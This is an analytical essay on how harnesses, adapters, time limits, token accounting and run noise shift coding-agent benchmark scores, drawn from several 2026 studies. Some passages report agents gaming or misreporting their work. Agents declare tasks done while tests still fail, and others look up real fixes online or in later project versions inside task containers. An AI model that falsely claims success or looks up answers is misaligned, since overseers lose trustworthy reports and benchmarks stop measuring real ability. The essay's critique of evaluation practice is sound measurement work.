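| Mux | Coder | 66.5 |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0 |

The same model, run in nine harnesses, placed from 4th to 40th on the leaderboard. Gorinova and colleagues emphasise the 21.8-point range in its scores, but a range depends on the two most extreme entries and tends to grow with the number of entries. Two of these harnesses differ by 8.1 points on average, which is still large enough to reorder models of similar strength.

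Random variation is unlikely to explain the spread. Most entries have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Even if that margin is one standard error, nine equally good harnesses would typically show a range of only 7 or 8 points.

Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, came last with Opus 4.6, trailing Terminus 2 by 4.9 points, but it beat Terminus 2 by 2.7 points with Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This may be an interaction between model and harness, with Fable 5 better suited to Claude Code than Opus 4.6 was. But Anthropic may also have improved Claude Code between the two results, and the Terminal-Bench team had repaired many of the tasks. The leaderboard entries can't separate these explanations.

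Other leaderboards have too few entries for even this comparison. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* covers one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%, so the newer model was much better in this harness. But all four models listed are from Anthropic, so the page doesn't show how a GPT model would do in Claude Code. Such gaps are common because developers mostly run models in their own harnesses, and the missing results are the ones needed to compare models across companies.

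### Why the size and cause remain unclear

The Terminal-Bench entries show that something other than the model changed the score. Gorinova and colleagues attribute the spread in scores to the harness, but they note that a leaderboard entry may not specify how much the model reasoned.

The effort setting alone can change scores considerably. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, while the number of output tokens grew elevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that in November Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

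Leaderboards also change their own harnesses, so two scores labelled "standard" can come from different prompts and budgets. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it announced a new default system prompt for the standard harness. The new prompt explicitly invited the model to carry information forward and said that the harness would execute the last action mentioned. A model tested earlier might have lost points because, without that invitation, it didn't keep notes. Testing Opus 4.8 also exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and ARC Prize said it would cap the cost of each game. GPT-6 Astra's runs later cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

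Then there is the choice of what to publish. Suppose a company tries *K* setups for its own model and reports the best result. In the notation used earlier, the published score is

$$y_{\text{published}} = \max_{k \le K}\,(\mu + \alpha + \beta_k + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_k)$$

where *k* numbers the setups. The maximum favours setups that really suit the model and runs that happened to go well. If all the setups were equally good and the run noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five would exceed the true score by 2.3 points on average, and the best of ten by 3.1. Real differences between setups can add much more. Opus 4.6's best Terminal-Bench score is 10 points above its average across the nine harnesses. If a competitor's score comes from a single untuned run, the comparison includes this advantage on one side only.

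Zeng and colleagues openly describe a selection rule of this kind. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game, which gave a result of 99%. Because only low scores could be replaced, and only by higher ones, the rule raises the average even if the second model is no better. The 99% also combines results from two models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they reran the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and reached 95.35%. Selection is unlikely to explain most of the rise from Sol's earlier 13.33% on the same games, but it prevents a precise estimate of what the harness added.

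Companies also choose which results to show. Mowshowitz describes the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement as somewhat selected to make its models look cheap for their scores, and notes that some include only OpenAI models. On an open leaderboard, harness builders may withhold poor results. These omissions would make the differences between harnesses look smaller than they are, while heavy tuning for the benchmark could make them look larger than users would find in ordinary work. We can't tell from the published entries which bias is stronger.

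Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require every submission to state the versions of its model, harness, environment and tasks. They also want each one to include at least one comparison, against a fixed baseline, that changes something other than the model.

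## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

The nine Terminal-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 came from separate submissions with their own settings, so we can't attribute the whole spread to the harnesses. A harness swap is more controlled because one experimenter runs the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses, with the same limits and grading, and compares the results task by task. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual benchmark, which keeps a small harness fixed to compare models.

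### What a paired difference measures

For model *i* on task *t*, let *y* be 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails. The tester subtracts the result in harness B from the result in harness A on each task, then averages the differences over all *n* tasks. In the notation used earlier, the average is

$$\bar{d}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_{iAt} - y_{iBt}) = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + (\gamma_{iA} - \gamma_{iB}) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_{iA} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{iB})$$

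The model effect α cancels because both runs use the same model. Apart from noise, this leaves the harness effect for that model, which combines the general harness effect with the interaction. An experiment with only one model can't separate those two effects, so it can't show whether another model would gain as much. It also can't rank models, because a ranking needs the model effect. It can show how badly a comparison of models across those two harnesses might mislead.

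Pairing makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model solves 23 of 50 tasks in one harness and 19 in the other, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the harnesses had run on separate samples of 50 tasks, the standard error would be nearly 10 points, because one sample might simply be easier. With the same tasks, only those on which the harnesses disagree matter. If *b* tasks pass only in harness A and *c* only in harness B, the standard error of the difference is

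$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

With five tasks going one way and one the other, this comes to 4.8 points, about half as much. The studies below mostly estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap instead. A program draws tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

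Some of the differences in task results between two harnesses would also appear between two runs of the same harness. An experiment that runs each task only once per harness can't separate these from differences that the harness caused.

### Similar pass rates and very different token counts

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses. Goose loads a listing of the project's files into the prompt at the start. OpenCode loads nothing in advance and works through a persistent loop of tool calls. OpenHands-SDK can delegate to sub-agents, retries internally and has explicit checking steps. The 50 tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a 400-task extension of Terminal-Bench. Vats and Golev drew them at random within eight categories before running anything. Each model attempted each task once in each harness, for a total of 300 runs.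 The instructions, tests and 15-minute limit were the same throughout, and the system prompts were nearly the same.

| | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |

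For a given model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax has a 95% interval from −18 to 0, which is about what the formula gives if the two harnesses had different outcomes on six tasks. The 2-point gap on Qwen has an interval from −12 to +8. These results are compatible with no difference between harnesses, or with one large enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard.

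Tokens per solved task is the total number of tokens used in all 50 runs, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with each model. Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of harness affects token use far more than success.

The direction is plausible, but the factor of 40 is doubtful. For OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, Vats and Golev added up input, output and cached tokens. Goose reports only a single total, which they used unchanged. Working back from their figures, Goose with Qwen used about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, while OpenCode used about 26,000 per turn. A harness normally resends the instructions, tool descriptions and history at every turn, which seems unlikely to fit into 750 tokens. Goose's counter may leave out cached text or cover only part of the run. Vats and Golev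 list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. They maintain that the ratio is robust because it uses totals, but this holds only if all three harnesses count tokens the same way.

Turn limits also differed. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no such setting and could continue until time ran out. OpenCode exceeded 40 turns in 12% of its runs with Qwen and 29% with MiniMax. It averaged close to the same number of turns as Goose, so the extra turns explain little of the token gap, but they may have helped OpenCode solve a few more tasks.

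*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in three harnesses on a revised set of repository tasks. Only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, a 1.7-point difference for Kimi K3. Changing the harness from Pi to mini-SWE-agent doubled Kimi K3's token use per solved task from 1.3 million to 2.6 million, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. Over the whole experiment, which covered more models, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between tasks or was unexplained.

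Vats and Golev also sorted the failed runs by how they ended. In OpenHands-SDK, the agent often declared the job done when the tests still failed (6 times with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax) or reached the turn limit (6 times with each). In Goose and OpenCode, failed runs most often stopped without declaring the job done, and none were labeled as false declarations. OpenCode also ran out of time on 5 tasks with Qwen and 10 with MiniMax. Because the pattern was similar with both models, Vats and Golev treat it as a property of the harness. They infer that Goose reports when it is stuck and that OpenCode commits only to solutions that pass.

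The labelling rules are too crude to support that inference. A run counts as a false declaration only if its log contains an explicit "finish" signal. If Goose and OpenCode don't send one, a run that ends with a confident wrong answer is labelled as stopping voluntarily. OpenCode runs could also never get the turn-limit label, because OpenCode had no turn limit. The failure types do vary with the harness, but the labelling rules may account for some of that variation.

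The same rules probably explain an inconsistency in the paper. The pass rates imply that Goose solved 24 tasks with Qwen and 19 with MiniMax, but the table of failure types lists 23 and 17. With MiniMax, the pass rates also imply 23 solved tasks each for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, but the table lists 22 and 21. The rules check for an error or time-out before they check whether the task was solved, so a run that fixed the problem and then ran out of time would count as a success in the pass rates but a failure in the table. With the lower counts, the largest gap between harnesses is 10 points instead of 8.

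### Native harnesses against general ones

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 does better in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Each model ran in its developer's harness and in deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies.

The tasks were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Arjmandi took 179 of them from four commercial codebases and another 77 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Each native pair first attempted all 256 tasks once. The main experiment used 80 of them: all 24 on which the two pairs had disagreed, 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Each model attempted these 80 tasks twice in each harness. Disagreements made up 30% of the chosen tasks but 9% of the full set, so the averages below might not hold for the full set.

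| Model | Tasks | Native, % | deepagents, % | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61 repository | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 contest | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository | 41.8 | 40.2 | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
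| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest | 100 | 100 | 0 | none |

Neither model did clearly better in its native harness. Arjmandi does not call the harnesses equivalent, because the intervals include advantages of several points in either direction.

For Opus 4.8, the average difference between harnesses is small because two larger differences partly offset each other. The native harness did worse on repository tasks and much better on contest problems. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random among the tasks, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arjmandi chose the split after seeing results for each group of tasks and could have divided them in other ways. Arjmandi did anticipate in the original plan that a native advantage might depend on the type of task. But there were only 19 contest problems, and GPT-5.5 solved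 all of them in both harnesses, so its results can't be used to check the pattern. Vats and Golev report a similar unresolved result. On eight tasks that required writing something new, OpenHands-SDK passed 69% of attempts and the other two harnesses passed 38%. If effects like these are real, the average harness effect on a benchmark depends on its mix of tasks.

The time limit affected the results more than the averages show. The experiment stopped each agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever changes it had made. The study also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in deepagents. Across all models, 81 graded runs reached the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch. Of those 81 runs, 32 were Opus 4.8 in deepagents, and 11 of these passed. Only one was Opus 4.8 in its native harness, and it failed.

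Under the design documents that Arjmandi deposited in June, a time-out counted as a failure. By that rule, Opus 4.8 in deepagents would fall from 50.0% to 43.1%, and the native harness would go from trailing by 1.25 points to leading by 5.6. It is reasonable to grade the patch from a timed-out run if the question is whether the agent found a fix, and to fail the run if the user needs the agent to finish. On this pool, the choice of rule mattered more than the measured difference between the harnesses.

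Arjmandi's first version, from August, also had an error in its cost figures. Providers charge less for cached input, the part of a prompt that repeats an earlier request. Some agent software includes cached tokens in the input count, and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's program always added them to the input count. Deepagents had already included them, so the program counted them twice and recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, as having 1,950.

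The August paper reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the native harness for one model and 1.8 times as much for the other. After the correction, the ratios were 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The corrected records are within 4% of OpenAI's charges but more than a quarter below Anthropic's, probably because 58 runs ended without reporting their usage. Depending on which harness the missing tokens belong to, the true ratio for Opus 4.8 could be from 0.7 to 2.3. These accounting problems are another reason to distrust the factor of 40 in Vats and Golev's study, where nobody checked the token counts against a bill.

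Some differences besides the harness remain. GPT-5.5 had 4 gigabytes of memory in its native harness and 8 in deepagents. Arjmandi lists its reasoning effort as medium in the native harness but gives no value for deepagents. Arjmandi therefore accurately describes the experiment as a comparison of deployed configurations.

Both models also ran in deepagents, which shows how much their native harnesses distorted the comparison between them. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points when each ran in its native harness, and by 4.4 when both ran in deepagents. The 2.5-point change is well within the uncertainty, so any distortion was too small to detect with 80 tasks.

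METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reached a similar result with a different measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR mostly measures horizons in two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before each action, several sub-agents propose actions, others rate them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one.

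METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether the two harnesses would give longer time horizons, comparing Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe probably had a slight edge, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements from native harnesses either.

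The native harnesses might have needed more tokens than the tests allowed. Opus 4.5 could use up to 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 up to 16 million, whichever harness they ran in. METR plotted each agent's results against the number of tokens used, and the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off. A new run with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon, so the token limit probably wasn't lowering Claude Code's result.

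In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This suggests that the effect of the harness depends on the model. It also means that each native harness was compared with whichever of METR's harnesses suited the model better. The finding that the native harnesses did no better is therefore stronger than it first appears, but it depends on METR having two harnesses to choose from, since Claude Code might have beaten Triframe with Opus 4.5.

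Behavior recorded in the run logs may explain why products built for daily use don't excel in such tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer of further help, as if a user were there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly. METR points out that people normally use these products interactively and can correct them along the way. Its tasks allow no human input, so the comparison covers only unattended work.

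METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that may suit Codex much better. The author doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller effect could still be large. METR expected to repeat such comparisons with new models and continues to add models to its time-horizon page. The February result covers two models from 2025, so we can't infer from it how much Claude Code adds to Claude Fable 5.2.

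A later test gave a native harness a small lead. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in running applications, ran GPT-5.6 Luna in five harnesses. Scores ranged from 35.0% to 42.5%, and Codex, the native harness, scored highest. If the test used 40 tasks, as the paper's test of time limits did, this range amounts to three tasks. Together, these experiments offer little support for the belief that a native harness gives a large and general advantage. However, they are too small to rule out a 5-point advantage, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

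### How well a harness is connected

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest spread between harnesses. It tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and four other harnesses on 350 real bug reports in eight programming languages. Every harness received the same prompt, with one attempt and one hour per task.

| Pass rate, % | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
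| OpenClaw | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3 | 58.3 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1 | 38.6 |
| nanobot | 60.9 | 47.4 |

The spread is 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weaker model. Replacing OpenClaw with GenericAgent lowers GLM 5.1's score by about 10 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 27. The size of a harness effect depends on the model, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that its direction can change as well.

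Each harness needs an adapter, which is software that connects it to the benchmark. The adapter starts the harness inside the task's container, passes it the bug report and collects the result in the format the grading program requires. General assistants such as OpenClaw don't do this by themselves. They may finish with a chat message, but the grading program accepts only a patch.

To test how much the adapter mattered, Zheng and colleagues reran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 using a minimal adapter. The model had to write the patch as text in its final answer, whereas the full adapter let it edit the files directly and then generated the patch from the changes. OpenClaw scored 19.1% with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

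Most of the difference came from whether patches could be applied, not from finding the bug. A text patch has to give exact line numbers and surrounding lines, and a small error makes it unusable. The grading program couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches made with the minimal adapter, compared with less than 1.5% of those made with the full adapter. The full adapter also prepared the workspace, added a shared prompt and removed stray files from the patch, so the 54-point gain reflects the combined effect of these changes, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

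This gain, made with the model and the harness unchanged, is twice as large as the widest spread between harnesses. A poor score in a harness swap might therefore come from a weak harness or from a weak adapter connecting it to the benchmark. Few testers would accept an adapter as crude as the minimal one, but smaller faults are harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark around OpenClaw, which then came first with both models. They didn't run a comparable test on the other four adapters, so we don't know how many points those harnesses lost because of their adapters.

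The harnesses also had different turn limits. Hermes Agent could take up to 300 turns, ZeroClaw 50 and nanobot 30, while OpenClaw averaged about 81 with GLM 5.1. nanobot may have scored poorly because it had to stop early. But the limits can't be the whole explanation, because ZeroClaw did almost as well as Hermes Agent with a sixth of the turn limit, and harnesses count turns differently. The adapters also ran OpenClaw without its web search, memory or sub-agents and gave Hermes Agent only its terminal and file tools, so the scores are for cut-down versions of these products.

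The task containers also needed correcting, because some contained later versions of the project in which an agent could look up the actual fix. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw by 8.0 points on the 300 tasks in languages other than Python, and GPT 5.5's by about 1 point or less. This flaw in the environment outside the harness had favoured Claude Opus 4.7 over GPT 5.5, although both ran in the same harness with the same adapter.

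The scores in the table also come from single runs. A later version of the paper adds two harnesses and a third model, and runs each model-harness pair three times in its main comparison. It also lists single runs in OpenClaw, where GLM 5.1 scores 72.0% and Qwen 3.6-flash 60.9%, compared with 73.4% and 66.0% in the June version. Qwen's 5-point fall in the same harness could come from chance or from changes to the setup. The 27.4-point spread is therefore not precise to a tenth of a point, though it is still too large for chance to explain.

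Two experiments from the autumn had similar connection problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Pi and OpenCode made the agent use one copy of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) while the grading program used another. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong copy and the grading program crashed.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 chains of successive requests, each building on earlier work. It tested several models in mini-SWE-agent and again in Pi, Codex CLI and OpenHands SDK. No model did better in the other three harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent, and between 67% and 90% of the chains had the same outcome when the harness changed. The estimated losses were 3 to 7 points, with intervals that include or touch zero. However, Pi had no time limit for individual commands, and four chains stalled for more than two hours on a single command.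 The benchmark counted these as failures. Four failures in 58 chains lower a score by almost 7 points, as much as the largest estimated loss.

A tester could reasonably count a missing time limit as part of Pi's design, since a user of Pi would have the same problem. But the mismatch between copies of Node arises only when Pi is used with that particular grading program. A harness effect meant to hold outside the benchmark should include the first kind of failure and exclude the second. Telling them apart requires reading the failed runs. METR did this when its native harnesses fell far behind on a task, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

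### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A harness can also change between releases. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. They ran a fixed copy of one Qwen model on their own server, so the provider couldn't change it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per task.

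The pass rate varied between 23% and 39% across releases, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. Later releases had longer system prompts and tool descriptions. They also took 18% more turns, and each turn sent the growing history again. The ten-minute limit may have hidden some improvement, since a release that works more slowly but more thoroughly would run out of time more often.

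Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the variation in pass rate to changes in the harness, because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of the task results. That agreement doesn't rule out chance. If identical runs disagree on 12.3% of tasks, a score based on 100 attempts has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically score about 10 points apart. The observed range was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but much of the variation could be noise.

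The changes in token use were much larger, and some came from a single update. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4 and had the same pass rate of 26%, but used 52% more tokens. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use more than doubled and the pass rate rose from 26% to 33%. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, and many such tools update themselves, so two testers who report results for "Qwen Code" without a version number may have run noticeably different harnesses.

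## Experiments that repeat the same run unchanged

Chance could explain part of every difference found in the harness swaps above. To see how large that part is, a tester repeats a run without changing the model, the harness, the tasks or anything else, and measures how much the score moves.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each of the twelve setups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup.

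Two runs usually differ by less than that range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten scores. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two runs of the same setup differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4 points about 6% of the time.

### Why identical runs differ

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model should choose the most probable token every time. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token is most probable. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can change the rest of the run.

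Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero diverged on a task that required adding a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

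Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in scores, and it sometimes changed what the tester was measuring. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness.

A score can stay fairly steady while the results on individual tasks change a lot. Suppose a model solves task *t* with probability *p*<sub>t</sub>, and chance affects each task separately. The standard deviation of its score on *n* tasks is then

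$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}$$

A task that the model always solves or always fails adds no run-to-run variation to the score. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 on some attempts but not others. For a score averaged over four attempts per task, the estimated standard deviation was 1.0 point. If every task had been given the same chance of success, the estimate would have been 1.75 points.

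The flip rate *f* is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. When two runs use the same setup, flips are equally likely in either direction and mostly cancel, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. With a flip rate of 12% on 500 tasks, 60 tasks change result, but the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.5 percentage points.

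Early coding agents also solved different tasks when the same run was repeated. *SWE-agent* (2024) ran GPT-4 in its own harness six times on a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but 32.7% were solved in at least one run. Its success rates for one and two attempts imply that any two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development at temperature zero, two pairs of runs with the same setup disagreed on 11.5% and 12.7% of tasks.

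Noise between repeated runs varies too much across experiments for a tester to rely on someone else's figure. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 scored between 79.6% and 80.6% in five runs on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports more noise, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points for three agents on a sample of 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

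Repeated runs can also confirm that a harness effect is real. These are the ten-run averages of Bjarnason and colleagues at each model's recommended temperature:

| Pass rate, % | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |

Each average has a standard error of half a point or less, so variation between runs can't explain why Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one harness and by half a point in the other. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym. R2E-Gym also stops after 100 tool calls, while nano-agent allows 500. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether something else did.

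### Harness swaps beside reruns

Bjarnason and colleagues measured reruns but didn't set out to compare harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han did both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model unchanged in at least one harness.

Liu and Han left out eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that needed a public web service for grading. They divided the rest into 45 hard tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and 447 others. They limited every run to 300 steps, not counting calls by sub-agents, and gave agents no web access because agents with access had looked up the real fixes.

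The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run. Two runs lost one or two tasks to technical faults, so their totals are smaller.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 14 of 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
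| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness leads throughout, and a lead in one run can disappear in the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, an 11-point lead, but each of the three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

On these hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% between reruns, 13% between harnesses and 26% between models. Changing the harness therefore altered about as many results as repeating the run unchanged.

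Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> and *q*<sub>t</sub> be the model's chances of solving task *t* in the two harnesses. A little algebra gives

$$f_{\text{swap}} = f_{\text{rerun}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2$$

where *f*<sub>rerun</sub> is the average rerun flip rate of the two harnesses. If one harness always solved 5% of the tasks and the other never did, the swap would flip 5 points more tasks than a rerun. If one harness raised the chance of success by 5 points on every task, it would flip only a quarter of a point more. The matching rates are good evidence that neither harness opens up a large set of tasks that the other can't do. They are weak evidence against a small advantage spread over many tasks.

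Liu and Han looked for such a set of tasks directly. With the two Qwen models, they took the cases in which only one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. The same harness solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different one did in 7. When they compared the two models instead, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases. These samples are so small that even 10 of 15 could be chance.

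The files that the agents edited are more informative. Liu and Han scored the overlap between the source files edited in two attempts at a task, with 1 meaning identical sets. Reruns averaged 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. Only the drop after a model swap was statistically significant.

The 447 other tasks allow a better test of small differences in pass rate. Four models ran on them:

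| Difference in pass rate, points | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

Claude Code scores 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on average over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For eight of the twelve differences in the table, the interval excludes a difference larger than 5 points. Liu and Han had planned to use a 10-point margin and tightened it to 5 after these runs.

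Switching harnesses can change the gap between two models even when its average effect across models is near zero. Going by the table, Opus 5.5's lead over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is 3.8 points larger in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. Chance could explain this, since a test of whether the four models differ in how much Claude Code helps them gave a p-value of 0.06.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in each harness on the larger set. In the first run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correcting for testing three pairs. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Someone who had done only the second run could have reported the 3.4-point gap as a harness effect.

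The same model also ran twice in each harness on two other kinds of benchmark. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals exclude any difference above 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Pairings that stand out

OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to attribute to run noise. The likely cause is that OpenCode limits a single response to 32,000 tokens and doesn't ask the model to continue when it reaches the limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts on the larger set, and 33 of them failed, usually before the agent had changed any file. Claude Code also cut off responses at its limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended there.

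Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. On 73 affected tasks, raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). They also added the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue to OpenCode, and tested it on 41 tasks where the first attempt had failed after a cut-off or without changing any file. The pass rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it.

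When Liu and Han reran the 41 failed tasks unchanged, 59% of the attempts succeeded. Without that control, they might have credited the message with rescuing 63% of the failures.

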